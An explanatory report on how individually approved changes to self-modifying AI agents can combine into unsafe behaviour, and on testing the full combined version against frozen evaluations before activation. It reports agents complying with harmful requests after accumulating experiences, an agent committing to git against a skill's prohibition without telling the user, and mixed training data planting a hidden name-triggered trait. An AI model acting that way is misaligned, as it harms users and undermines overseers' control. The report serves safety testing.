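# Testing combined changes to self-modifying AI systems before activation

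## Self-modifying systems and how their changes are approved

A self-modifying AI system proposes *changes* to how it will behave later. A change may modify the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training, or its *harness*, which is the prompts, memory, skills, tools and control code around the model that shape its behaviour. Before a change takes effect, a person or an automatic check usually reviews it, usually separately from other changes.

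Two changes can each be harmless alone but harmful together, and a reviewer who looks at them separately will approve both. The remedy is to test the complete version that would run if every pending change went live, using a fixed set of test cases and without letting its actions take effect. If it is less safe than the current version by more than a limit set beforehand, the current version stays in use.

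### What such a system can change

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as self-evolving when its own observations, actions, feedback or execution records update something it will use again, so that its later behaviour changes. An assistant that writes to a collection of documents and later acts on what it wrote meets this definition, but one that only looks things up in a fixed collection does not. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction but considers only the harness. Learning a reusable procedure can revise the harness, while adding entries to a log or shortening an overlong conversation by fixed rules does not. The paper also requires that a later run load what an earlier run produced, so a lesson that is lost when the session ends does not count.

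Within the harness, prompts are standing instructions, and memory holds facts and experience that the agent carries from one session to the next. A skill is a file of instructions for a recurring job, which the agent opens when the job comes up. Tools are functions the agent uses to act, such as a database query or a bank transfer. Control code determines when to call the model, when to retry and when to stop. These categories overlap. In *EvoAgent* (2026), a framework for agents that learn skills, a skill can name plugins, which the framework mounts when it loads the skill. Editing what looks like a text file can therefore change which tools the agent has.

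Systems from 2025 and 2026 cover most of this range. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025), a model writes its own training data, and a short training run on that data changes its weights. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests each new version on coding benchmarks. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), the weights stay fixed, and the model proposes edits to its own prompts, tools and control code based on records of its failures.

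### From proposal to activation

Typically, the system proposes a change, a person or program reviews it and accepts or rejects it, and an accepted change becomes active. The version running in the meantime is the *incumbent*. If the reviewer rejects the change, the incumbent stays as it is.

Warp, a company that makes a terminal and coding environment, includes people in this process. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) describes an agent that sorts the issues people file on Warp's open-source project. When the agent left a label off one issue, a maintainer commented to explain which label he had expected and why. Another agent, which runs on a schedule, collected such feedback and drafted the smallest edit to the sorting agent's skill file that would capture it. It submitted the edit as a pull request, the usual way programmers submit code for review. A human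 reads, approves and merges the request, and the sorting agent uses the edited skill on its next run.

Other systems put a test where Warp has a person. In the Self-Harness procedure, Zhang and colleagues divide their test tasks into a held-in part, whose failures the model sees when it drafts changes, and a held-out part, which it never sees. They count the tasks passed in each part, first with the incumbent and then with the incumbent plus one change. Writing Δ_in and Δ_out for the two differences, they accept the change if

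Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_out) > 0,

which means that neither count falls and at least one rises. The model can propose several changes in the same round. The procedure measures each one against the same incumbent and then merges the compatible ones that passed. The published algorithm contains no acceptance test for the merged version. It becomes the incumbent first, and its score comes at the start of the next round, where it serves as the baseline for new proposals.

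This is *isolated review*, which means judging one change on its own, without the other pending or recently accepted changes. Warp's reviewer, seeing one small edit, is in much the same position. Isolated review is a reasonable way to find out whether a change does its job, and it makes it easy to tell which change caused a problem, but it cannot show what two changes do together. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes "Patches pass alone but fail together" among the warning signs engineers should look for in their logs.

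Different kinds of change may also arrive by different routes, so any one reviewer is less likely to see them together. In *EvoAgent*, an agent can only propose a change to a skill, while long-term memory has a separate write path. Anthropic offers developers a process called dreaming, which goes over an agent's past sessions and reorganises its memory. The developer chooses whether the result takes effect automatically or waits for review, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). According to Anthropic's documentation, *Dreams*, the process writes a new memory store and leaves the old one untouched, so the developer can discard the result. Having both versions makes it easier to test the new memory before it takes effect, but a developer who picks the automatic setting gives up that chance.

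The last step, *activation*, is when the new version replaces the current one and its actions begin to have effects. It may not happen at the same time as acceptance. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can store a document or a preference without yet letting it influence any decision; it may do so later, when the agent retrieves it. The version to be tested therefore has to include accepted changes that have not yet affected any decision.

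A system can even activate a change before testing it. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the agent writes rules for its own behaviour and an outside program controls which rules persist. When that program has no suitable old sessions to replay, it applies the rule in the next three sessions and checks whether the original failure recurs, so the rule affects the agent's behaviour while it is still being tested.

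### The terms of a combined test

In this report, the *candidate* is the complete version that would run if all the pending changes went live. With three pending changes, it contains all three plus everything already in the incumbent. Tayebati and colleagues use the word for a single proposed rule, and the Self-Harness paper uses it for the incumbent with one change applied. A report that "the candidate passed" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which meaning its writer intended.

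Changes are compared against a *frozen evaluation set* of test cases, graders (the programs or people that score the system's behaviour) and recorded baseline results. These are all fixed in advance and kept out of the system's reach so that it cannot pass a test by weakening the grader. *AskALCF* (2026) is a small-scale example, a support system for the users of a supercomputing facility. Each change is tested against a frozen reference made by experts and accepted only if the cases it targets improve while a group of control cases stays stable. Wei and colleagues let a system revise the provisional checks inside its own harness but never the final assessment, including the records that determine the result. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the sandbox where the agent works.

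Some cases in the set are *protected cases*, which the system handled correctly before and must continue to handle correctly. Tayebati and colleagues take their protected cases from recorded sessions and track each measure separately, so a session that went wrong on one measure is still protected on the measures where it scored well. A rule that fixes the original failure but breaks something else in the same session will therefore fail the test.

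A *shadow test* runs the candidate beside the incumbent without letting the candidate's actions take effect. Software engineers normally use the term for tests on live traffic. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes copying real requests to both versions, returning only the current version's responses to users, and collecting the new version's responses for comparison. Live traffic includes situations nobody thought to write down, and engineers don't have to invent test data. A frozen set lacks that variety, but its cases have known right outcomes and stay the same from one comparison to the next. From here on, shadow tests use inputs from the frozen evaluation set unless the text mentions live traffic.

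The remaining term is the *safety-regression threshold*, the largest loss on a safety measure at which activation is still allowed. Let s be a safety measure on which higher is better, and let ε be the threshold. Activation is allowed only if

s(incumbent) − s(candidate) ≤ ε.

Suppose the incumbent handles 98% of the protected cases correctly and the candidate handles 96%. The loss is two percentage points, so the candidate can be activated if the threshold ε is three points but not if it is one. Whoever runs the test has to set ε before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to justify a threshold that the candidate meets.

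Tayebati and colleagues use a rule of this type. It rejects a change if any measure, scored from 0 to 1, drops by 0.05 or more in any replayed case, even if other scores improve. The measures cover how reliably the agent completes its tasks, so the threshold is on performance, though the researchers note that the same check could be applied to safety or permission signals. They also replay their whole collection of cases under all the accumulated rules together, which comes close to testing a candidate in the full sense. But those rules are already active, so the replay would reveal a bad combination only after it had begun to affect the agent's behavior.

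### An invented example: the refund agent

In a hypothetical case, a shop uses an AI agent to pay refunds by bank transfer. The current version keeps nothing between conversations. When a customer is due a refund, the agent asks for the account details, reads them back, waits for the customer to confirm them and sends the money. Customers complain that this is slow, and the agent proposes three changes.

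Change A stores each customer's payout account in memory so that returning customers do not have to retype it. Change B adds a prompt instruction telling the agent not to ask for confirmation when it already has the account details. Change C adds an order-lookup tool that shows the agent what the customer bought and when.

A reviewer tests change A on the current version of the agent. When a returning customer asks for a refund, the agent finds a bank account in memory, shows it to the customer and asks whether it is still right. Change A is safe on its own because a customer who has since changed banks can correct the account at this point.

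Another reviewer tests change B. The agent has no stored details at the start of each conversation, so it must ask for the account number. Once the customer types it, the agent skips the second question and pays. The number is a minute old and came from the customer, so change B is also safe on its own. Change C only reads order records and moves no money, so it passes without discussion.

Suppose A and B are both active. A customer receives a refund in March, closes the account it was paid into in June, and is due another refund in September. The agent finds the March account details in memory, so under the new instruction it does not ask for them, and it sends the money to the closed account.

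| Changes active | Account details when the request arrives | What the agent does | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Asks, then confirms | Current account |
| A | Stored in March | Shows them and asks | Current account, after the customer corrects it |
| B | None | Asks, then pays | Current account |
| A and B | Stored in March | Pays without asking | Outdated account |

This is a *compositional failure*, a harm that appears when several changes are active together but not under any smaller subset of them. Here, the system is safe with A alone, B alone or neither. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A change to a prompt adds a person named Bob to the group that may use the stored bank accounts, and a change to memory adds a new bank account to the store. Bob gains access to the new account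 only when both changes are active.

The reviewers in the refund example carefully examined the incumbent with A, B and C separately, but no one has run the version about to go live, which combines all three. Running it would expose the problem only if a test case included a returning customer whose account had changed. Even then, someone would have to know whether one misdirected refund in a few hundred is a reason to stop. Before the candidate goes live, the person who signs off on it therefore needs to decide what to test, what to compare it against, and what limit to apply.

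## How individually safe changes become harmful together

### What isolated review leaves unmeasured

Testing two changes together involves comparing four versions of the system: the incumbent (00), the incumbent with only the first change (10), with only the second (01), and with both (11). Each version is scored on a measure of harm, h, such as the share of test cases in which the agent does something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on compositional safety failures, test these four versions while keeping the user's request, the model and the rest of the harness the same.

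If neither change affected what the other does, their effects on harm would simply add up. The first adds h(10) − h(00) and the second adds h(01) − h(00), so the version with both should have a harm of h(10) + h(01) − h(00). The *interaction* is the difference between the harm it really has and this prediction:

I = h(11) − h(10) − h(01) + h(00).

Isolated review yields h(00), h(10) and h(01), but these put no limit on h(11). Some invented figures:

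| Case | h(00) | h(10) | h(01) | h(11) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 1% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 0 |
| Changes are worse together | 1% | 2% | 2% | 12% | +9 points |
| Second change repairs the first | 1% | 8% | 1% | 1% | −7 points |

Reviewers see the same numbers in the first two rows. Small losses that only add up can become a problem over many changes, but a reviewer can at least estimate the total by adding them. Reviewers would have no reason to expect 12% from the first three columns. The last row shows the opposite mistake, where a reviewer considering a change in isolation rejects it even though it would have been fine alongside the other one.

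In the test case of the returning customer who has changed banks, let h be 1 if the refund agent sends the money to a closed account and 0 otherwise. Then h is 0 with neither change, 0 with either change alone, and 1 with both, so the interaction is 1 and all of the harm comes from the combination.

Three changes give eight possible versions of a system, including the one with no changes. The version with all three can be unsafe even when the other seven are safe. Zhang and colleagues also found failures of this type, so testing every pair of changes would not be enough.

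### Each change supplies half of what the harm requires

In the simplest mechanism, a harmful action has two preconditions and each change meets one of them. In Zhang and colleagues' example of Bob and the new bank account, the prompt change adds Bob to the group and the memory change adds the account. A standing rule in the harness allows group members to use the stored accounts, so together the changes let him use the new one. Neither reviewer had reason to check that rule because nobody had changed it.

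Skills can combine in the same way. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who installs a research assistant skill that can only read files and a helper skill that can only use the network. An agent with both can read a private file and send it out.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this. A system has a set of capabilities, and each rule makes another capability available only when all the rule's preconditions are present. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is the result of applying the rules to A until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. Spera shows that two sets can each be safe while their union is not.

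Three capabilities are enough to prove it. Call them u₁, u₂ and f, let f be the forbidden one, and let the only rule be that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe, because the rule also needs u₂.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe for the same reason.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

In the bank example, u₁ is Bob's membership of the group, u₂ is the new account in memory, and f is Bob's access to that account.

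The proof requires a rule with at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, anything reachable from the union would already be reachable from one of the two sets, and checking the sets separately would be enough. Joint preconditions are common in practice. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs in which agents used several tools, although most are presumably harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight.

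Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old. The same effect occurs in logic programming and in Petri nets, a standard model of concurrent processes, and security researchers have studied for decades how permissions combine to give someone more access than intended. The theorem doesn't show how often such failures occur. It also assumes a complete list of the rules and forbidden capabilities, which nobody has for an agent run by a language model. Anyone who had that list could quickly compute the closure of the whole system and would hardly need a test.

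Another assumption in Spera's model matters more for self-modifying systems, because real changes often take things away. The model assumes that a system never loses a capability and that adding capabilities can only make more things reachable. Every subset of a safe set is therefore safe, so taking something away can never cause harm in the model.

### One change removes a safeguard the other needed

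The refund agent fails in this way because storing payout accounts was safe only while the agent asked customers to confirm them, and the other change removed that step.

Telephone engineers met this problem long before language models existed, and called it *feature interaction*. Suppose a parent blocks outgoing calls to a certain number, and a family friend forwards her calls to that number. The child can then reach the blocked number by dialing the friend, even though both features work as designed. Zhang and colleagues trace their subject to this literature, citing a 2003 review by Muffy Calder and colleagues, and to 1990s research on software components that work separately but not when assembled.

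*One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A project had a skill called checkpoint, which saved a note about unfinished work and prohibited any change to the state of git, the program that records versions of the code. With only this skill installed, the agent wrote the note and did not change git's state. The researchers then added a similar skill called checkpoint-2. The agent used the new skill, committed the work to git, and did not tell the user which skill it had followed.

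The cause is how the agent loads skills. It sees a list of names and short descriptions, chooses one skill, and only then receives that skill's full instructions. A prohibition in the body of a skill therefore has no effect if the agent opens a different one. Neither skill is faulty, and a team that had no objection to commits would be happy with checkpoint-2. The combination is harmful here because this team did object, had written a prohibition, and had good reason to expect it to work.

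Both runs completed the task, so a test that checks only for completion would pass them both. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. Adding a similar skill diverted about one run in five from the installed skill without lowering task completion. A combined test therefore has to check whether the system obeyed the prohibitions.

### Instructions conflict or crowd each other out

Two instructions can each be sensible alone but impossible to follow together. Suppose the shop's agent currently refuses all refunds above $500. One change allows larger refunds if a manager approves them. Another tells the agent to finish every conversation without handing over to staff. With only the first change, the agent asks a manager about large refunds. With only the second, it keeps refusing them and needs no manager. With both, when a customer is owed $800, the agent must either disobey the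 instruction about staff or pay without approval. Which it does depends on the model, the wording and perhaps the order of the instructions, so reviewers can't predict it just by reading the two changes.

Compatible instructions can also interfere with each other when there are many of them. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules at once, about things such as length, required words and the exact closing phrase. With 80 rules, none of the models produced a response that obeyed every rule.

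An agent can become less likely to follow all of its rules as more are added, even if the rules don't interact. If it follows each rule 99% of the time, regardless of what else is in the prompt, it will follow all of 10 rules about 90% of the time and all of 80 rules only 45% of the time. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) separates this effect from interactions between instructions. As the number of instructions grew, the share of responses that satisfied all of them fell steadily, while success on individual instructions held up better. Some instructions did become much harder to follow when combined with others, which is a real interaction.

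Models tend to miss more instructions as the number of instructions grows. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) surveys the research and describes a 2025 experiment that gave models up to 500 instructions, each asking for a particular word in a business report. The best of 20 models followed 68% of the instructions when given all 500. Some models were almost flawless up to a certain number and then got worse quickly. Reviewing each change separately can miss this decline. If the current system's prompt has room for one more instruction, two changes that add one each will both pass, but together they will exceed the limit.

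How much this matters for safety depends on the type of instruction. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a formatting rule together with other work, such as arithmetic problems. Compliance fell most for rules about what to do at the end of the response, by up to 50 percentage points, and barely fell for prohibitions such as "use no commas". Mittal's explanation is that a prohibition applies at every word the model writes, whereas a duty at the end comes long after the instruction. If the same holds for safety rules, adding other tasks to a prompt should reduce compliance with "never reveal an account number" less than with "before closing, check that the refund went through". But the test used formatting rules and older models, with only six items of each type. Mittal also found that a reminder at the end of the prompt restored most of the lost compliance.

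### Harmless experiences and skills accumulate

Many self-modifying agents store short accounts of how they completed past tasks and retrieve a few of them when a similar task comes up. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect these accounts from harmless tasks only. The agents then carried out more harmful requests than before, and the number rose as they retrieved more accounts at a time.

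In the reviewed cases where a retrieved experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one, most of the experiences described how to complete a task, with steps such as opening or placing an object or submitting a form. An agent that sees several examples of completed tasks is more inclined to complete the current one, and nothing in the examples shows it when to refuse.

To test whether longer prompts alone caused the increase in harmful compliance, Zhao and colleagues replaced the experiences with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o complied with 37% of one set of harmful web-browsing requests before it had any experiences, 51% with them, and 38% with the extra instructions. This suggests that the content of the experiences caused the increase, so the effect is different from crowding.

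It is less clear whether this is an interaction in the formula's sense. An experience can look harmless to a reader and still make the agent slightly more compliant when it is the only one in the prompt. Ten of those would produce a large effect by addition alone. Zhang and colleagues cite *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (Bingyu Yan and others, 2026) as showing that individually benign experiences can jointly weaken an agent's safety boundary. Whether the effects interact or only add up, a reviewer who judges experiences by reading them one at a time will approve them all.

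Skills that pass their checks separately can still interfere with each other, although the tests showing this found lower performance rather than dangerous behavior. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for pairs of skills where adding either one to an agent's existing collection doesn't lower its success rate, but adding both does. In one experiment, they let in every skill that had passed its individual checks, without testing the skills jointly. The agent ended up with 58 skills instead of 37 and solved 64% of the tasks instead of 72%.

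Shang and colleagues also point out that an agent can see its existing skills when it writes new ones. The agent can therefore copy reasoning from a flawed skill into later skills that never refer to the flawed one. As a result, two changes in a queue may look independent even though one is partly copied from the other.

### Training data that is harmless until mixed

The examples so far involve the harness. The clearest evidence about changes to weights comes from experiments on small models by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. These 5,000 examples contained numbers and no German. They also collected 100,000 number lists that the same model wrote for other users without the German instruction.

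A model trained only on the 5,000 examples never answered in German, and neither did one trained only on ordinary lists. A model trained on both answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it did not. If h is the rate of German answers to prompts that mention Michael, the four values are 0, 0, 0 and 72%, the same pattern as in the refund example. Longer training does not explain the result, because training on the 5,000 examples alone for as many steps as the full mixture still produced no German.

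Clarke and colleagues suggest the following explanation. In the 5,000 examples, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so these examples don't establish which of them goes with the hidden German trait. Training tends to attach the trait to the task, and the trait does not show up in ordinary conversation. The clean data, ordinary lists that contain the same task without the trait, rules out the task, so the model learns to attach the trait to the name.

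Speaking German is harmless, but the researchers also saw a weaker version of the effect with a harmful trait. They trained a model on examples of cheating on a task's grading criteria, under a prompt that asked it to cheat. Mixing in clean examples raised the model's rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

The models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and one of them learned the German trait without any clean data when the training set was large enough. The effect is strongest when the two datasets closely resemble each other in task and format, which is quite likely in a system that writes its own training data in batches. An auditor of such a system who trains a trial model on each new batch separately could find nothing wrong with any batch.

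### What a better-informed reviewer can catch

Reviewing each change more carefully helps with changes that are bad on their own. But more test cases, stricter graders and a cleverer reviewer only make the estimate of h(10) more accurate. The person reviewing the stored payout accounts could have spent a week on them without finding out that a colleague was about to approve removing the confirmation question.

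A reviewer who can see the full current state of the system, including the other pending changes, can catch several types of failure.

If one change is already active when the other comes up for review, testing the second on the current version measures h(11) directly. The shop would have caught its error this way if it had activated the stored accounts first and then tried the new instruction on a returning customer whose account had changed. When both changes are pending at the same time, h(11) goes unmeasured unless someone deliberately tests them together.

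Careful reading can also reveal plain contradictions. Shang and colleagues use a language model to compare each new skill with the existing ones and reject it if it contradicts them, invents facts or recommends something unsafe. Removing this check lowered the agent's task success by 4 percentage points, while removing the joint test lowered it by 8. This suggests that the joint test catches more, but the evidence is weak because the difference is only about two of the 50 tasks.

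Known dangerous combinations are the easiest to look for. Wang and colleagues built a checker that lists what each skill can do, combines the lists for all installed skills, and compares the result with ten forbidden patterns, such as reading files and sending data out. The check takes less than a millisecond per installation, but when people audited a sample of its warnings, only about one in five was a real risk. Even a real risk does not always lead to harm. In trials with skills that together allowed an agent to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 started the download every time it received a direct request, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused.

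The remaining failures depend on how the model behaves, so finding them requires running the changes together. A reviewer can't tell from the text of two skills which one the agent will open, and Yan and colleagues note that the answer may depend on a request nobody has made yet. Nor can a reviewer tell by reading how many instructions a model can follow, or what it will learn from two sets of data together.

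### Why nobody can test every combination

If a system has retained 40 changes, those changes form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs and 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 triples. With 100 test cases for each combination, testing all the pairs requires 78,000 runs and testing all the triples requires 988,000. The next change adds 40 pairs and 780 triples.

Zhang and colleagues count only combinations of different types of component, and they use three types: memory, prompts and skills, and tools. If the 40 changes are spread as evenly as possible over these types, they would count 533 pairs and 2,366 triples. The number of triples still grows with the cube of the number of changes, and their method leaves out the pair of checkpoint skills because both are the same type.

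Testing the complete candidate avoids the problem, because that one version contains all 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Other subsets of the changes may be dangerous, but they will not run unless someone later removes a change. The test still needs cases that make the relevant changes act together. Zhang and colleagues point out that two changes can both be present throughout testing without affecting the same action, then do so for the first time when a user makes a new kind of request.

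## Experiments that measured failures from combined changes

### Four versions of the same agent

Zhang and colleagues used the four-version comparison to make the most direct measurement so far of compositional failure in self-modifying systems. Every change in their study came from a published method for improving agents. Nobody wrote a change to cause harm, and the agent read no hostile text.

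The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model, and its weights stayed fixed. Its harness was built on A-Evolve, a framework that gives access to each editable part of a harness in the same way. A different method changed each part. ReasoningBank wrote memories from past runs, GEPA rewrote prompts, Voyager wrote skills, and Alita built tools. Each change is the kind a real system produces, but the researchers had to combine the methods themselves because most self-modifying systems have only one built in.

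The researchers counted results in *panels*, each consisting of one user request and two changes to different parts of the harness. They ran four versions of each panel: with neither change, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. They fixed the list of panels before looking at how the combined versions behaved, so they could not favour pairs that had already turned out badly.

The failure rate includes only *eligible* panels, those in which the incumbent handles the request safely and each change on its own leaves the agent safe and able to do the job. If one change already causes harm alone, harm with both is no evidence about the combination. Requiring that the agent can still do the job excludes changes that a reviewer would have rejected anyway, such as one that keeps the agent safe by stopping it from working.

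The researchers counted an eligible panel as a failure if the version with both changes broke a safety rule that the other three versions kept. A bad grade alone was not enough, so they also checked the tool calls, their arguments and the state of the simulated environment afterwards for evidence that having both changes active caused the unsafe behaviour.

A set of three changes is eligible only if all seven smaller versions, including every pair, are safe and useful.

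### How often pairs and triples failed

| Benchmark | Changes combined | Tested | Eligible | Failures | Failures per eligible case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2 | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 2 | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |
| AgentDojo | 3 | 540 | 138 | 15 | 10.9% |
| Agent Security Bench | 3 | 681 | 578 | 3 | 0.5% |

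Agent-SafetyBench is missing from the lower rows because only 9 of its 637 triples were eligible.

The rates differ by a factor of ten, mostly because of how the researchers built the panels. On AgentDojo they used only the banking environment and 60 variants of a single task, in which a user asks for a refund calculation. They had one memory change, nine prompt changes and one tool change. Every panel pairs the tool change with one of the other ten changes, which gives 60 × 10 = 600 panels. All 22 failures therefore involve the same tool. A different tool might have produced many more failures or none, and 157 eligible panels are much weaker evidence than 157 unrelated pairs of changes would be.

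The main problem with the Agent-SafetyBench result is the small sample. The researchers produced changes from seven tasks and tested them on 13 others, but only 11 of the 182 panels were eligible. Two of those 11 failed, which is the highest failure rate in the table but also the least certain, with a standard 95% interval from about 2% to 52%.

Agent Security Bench covers ten agents in roles such as finance, law and medicine, and the researchers kept 47 of its ordinary tasks. The tool change gave each agent one powerful function its tasks did not need, such as managing credentials or shutting down a system. The researchers dropped tasks whose wording might have justified using it. Before combining the changes, they also threw out 61 of 235 sets because the agent failed its task or used the new function with neither change or only one. Because of this screening, 91% of the panels were eligible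 here, compared with 26% on AgentDojo and 6% on Agent-SafetyBench. The researchers then tried the remaining changes on a broad range of tasks, including many where the two were unlikely to affect each other. On AgentDojo they had concentrated on one task where the changes were compatible.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether these failures occur at all under fair conditions. They say explicitly that they are not estimating how common the failures are in any deployed system. That would have required sampling changes and requests from a system in use, but they selected the changes and requests themselves to allow a controlled comparison.

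Some of these failures may also be due to chance, especially at the lowest rate. If an agent misused a tool at random in 1.5% of runs, whatever changes were active, the fourth version would misbehave in about 1.5% of the panels where the other three behaved. That would produce about 19 failures in the 1,243 eligible panels, the number observed, even if the changes did not interact. The inspection of tool calls is a partial safeguard, since it should reveal whether the two changes contributed to the agent's behavior. Running each version many times would be a better one, but the paper gives no results from repeated runs. The AgentDojo rate is harder to attribute to chance, because an agent that misbehaved at random in 14% of runs would often have failed in the single-change versions too.

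### A new rule against behaviour that already worked

Tayebati and colleagues, also working without an attacker, studied how often a rule that an agent writes to fix one failure breaks something else. They ran agents on AppWorld (tasks that require operating several simulated apps), Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) and τ²-bench (customer service conversations for an airline and a shop). They used four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 16 runs of the self-modifying harness, each matched with a run of the same agent without the harness.

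The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the harness accepted 1,244 and rejected 1,062. It decided many of these by monitoring a few later sessions, a method that cannot detect damage to protected cases. It tested the rest by replaying recorded sessions with the new rule in force, and accepted 420 and rejected 383. Of the rules rejected after replay, 172 did not clearly improve the failure they were written for. The other 211 did, but they lowered the score on a protected case by more than the permitted margin.

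The researchers stress that these 211 rules are 55% of the replay rejections. They are 26% of all 803 rules that replay decided, so about one proposed rule in four would have looked like a success to a reviewer who tested only the original failure. Some of the damage was large. One rule cut a task-completion score by 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The true figure could be higher or lower. Each test used at most two protected cases, which the harness did not pick for their relevance to the new rule, so the tests must have missed some damage. Agents also vary from run to run, so a small drop in one replay can be due to chance. The researchers did not measure how often a second replay would have led to the same decision.

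The comparison also doesn't show what the new rule conflicted with. Replay runs the new rule with all the rules then active, but compares the result with the score from when the session was first recorded, so rules accepted in between may account for some of the drop. The 211 cases show that a local fix often coincides with damage elsewhere. They don't strictly count as compositional failures, because nobody tested whether the same rule would have been harmless without the earlier ones.

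### Collections that get worse as they grow

Tayebati and colleagues also measured how the agent's performance changed as accepted rules accumulated. They split each run into four quarters and compared the agent's task-completion score with that of the unmodified agent on the same tasks. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, the self-modifying agent was ahead by 0.017 in the first quarter, 0.009 in the second and 0.006 in the third, but behind by 0.016 in the last. Over the same period, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed its own test, and the harness's check on the accumulated rules did not catch the decline.

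The researchers offer two explanations. The useful parts of the text may have become harder to pick out as the collection grew, because the agent went from reading 1.5 times as much text per turn as the unmodified agent to 2.5 times as much. Alternatively, some rules may have given conflicting advice. Their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The effect is small and comes from one run. A trend this strong would appear by chance about 2% of the time, but the researchers had quarter-by-quarter data for five runs, so the chance that at least one would show it by luck is about 10%. The other AppWorld run in that group, with GPT-5.6 Terra, went from 10 rules to 47 and stayed ahead throughout. The scores also measure whether the agent finished its work, so a decline in safety could have been larger, smaller or absent.

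Shang and colleagues saw a bigger swing when they let an agent keep every skill it wrote. Their study has no attacker either. With three hand-written skills the agent solved 46% of 50 command-line tasks. Its success then changed as follows:

| Round | Skills | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% |

Nobody screened these skills, so some of the decline must come from skills that were bad on their own. The 8-point loss described earlier, from skills that passed individual checks but were not tested together, is better evidence about combinations. Both results come from the same 50 tasks. The uncertainty ranges are about 30 percentage points wide and overlap in the middle rounds, so the researchers rely more on the curve's rise and fall than on a comparison of any two points on it.

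The same 179 skills still helped on short tasks. On 200 tasks that each needed a single command, the agent solved 65.5% with them and 57.5% with the three hand-written skills. Much of the decline on the original tasks was in the hardest group, where success fell from 53% in the second round to 35% in the fifth. Shang and colleagues think long tasks suffer more because the agent consults more skills during them. A test made up of short, easy cases could therefore miss this kind of problem.

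Neither of these studies measured safety. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, did, using a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. They gave it three rounds of ordinary software problems and let it write down strategies from its attempts. They then sent it requests for harmful code from a benchmark called RedCode-Gen:

| | Before | With accumulated strategies |
|---|---|---|
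| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Carried out the harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% |

Refusals fell by 45 percentage points. The paper's text describes this as a 45% reduction, which is nearly equivalent here only because the agent's refusal rate started close to 100%. After the change, a quarter of requests ended with neither a refusal nor working harmful code, so the fall in refusals alone would overstate the harm. The test included harmful requests, but nobody had tampered with the agent's memory.

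This before-and-after comparison does not show whether one bad strategy caused the drop, many strategies each contributed a little, or the strategies had this effect only in combination. It also does not show how much the longer prompt contributed, although the length test by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that length is not the main cause.

Shao and colleagues studied changes to weights in more detail by training two small models for 200 steps on tasks the models had invented and testing their safety every ten steps. Safety fell throughout training. This looks like many small losses adding up, because a single bad combination would more likely show as a sudden drop.

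### Pairs of skills from a public registry

The agents in these experiments changed their own harness or weights, but an agent can also add skills published by strangers. Wang and colleagues downloaded 1,520 such skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and ran them through the checker described earlier. Individually, 651 of the skills matched none of its ten forbidden patterns. These 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and in 47,075 of them (22%) the two skills together matched a pattern. The survey ran no agents and involved no attacker, so it counts pairs that could cause harm.

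Most of the warnings were false. The checker searches for telltale words and code, so it can flag a skill as handling credentials because its documentation says that no API keys are needed. The researchers sampled 20 warnings for each pattern, 200 in all, for an audit. Two language models classified each one, and a person made the final decision. After weighting the patterns by how common they were, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of the warnings were valid, with a 95% interval from 11% to 27%. The person saw both models' answers before deciding, and nobody repeated the audit independently.

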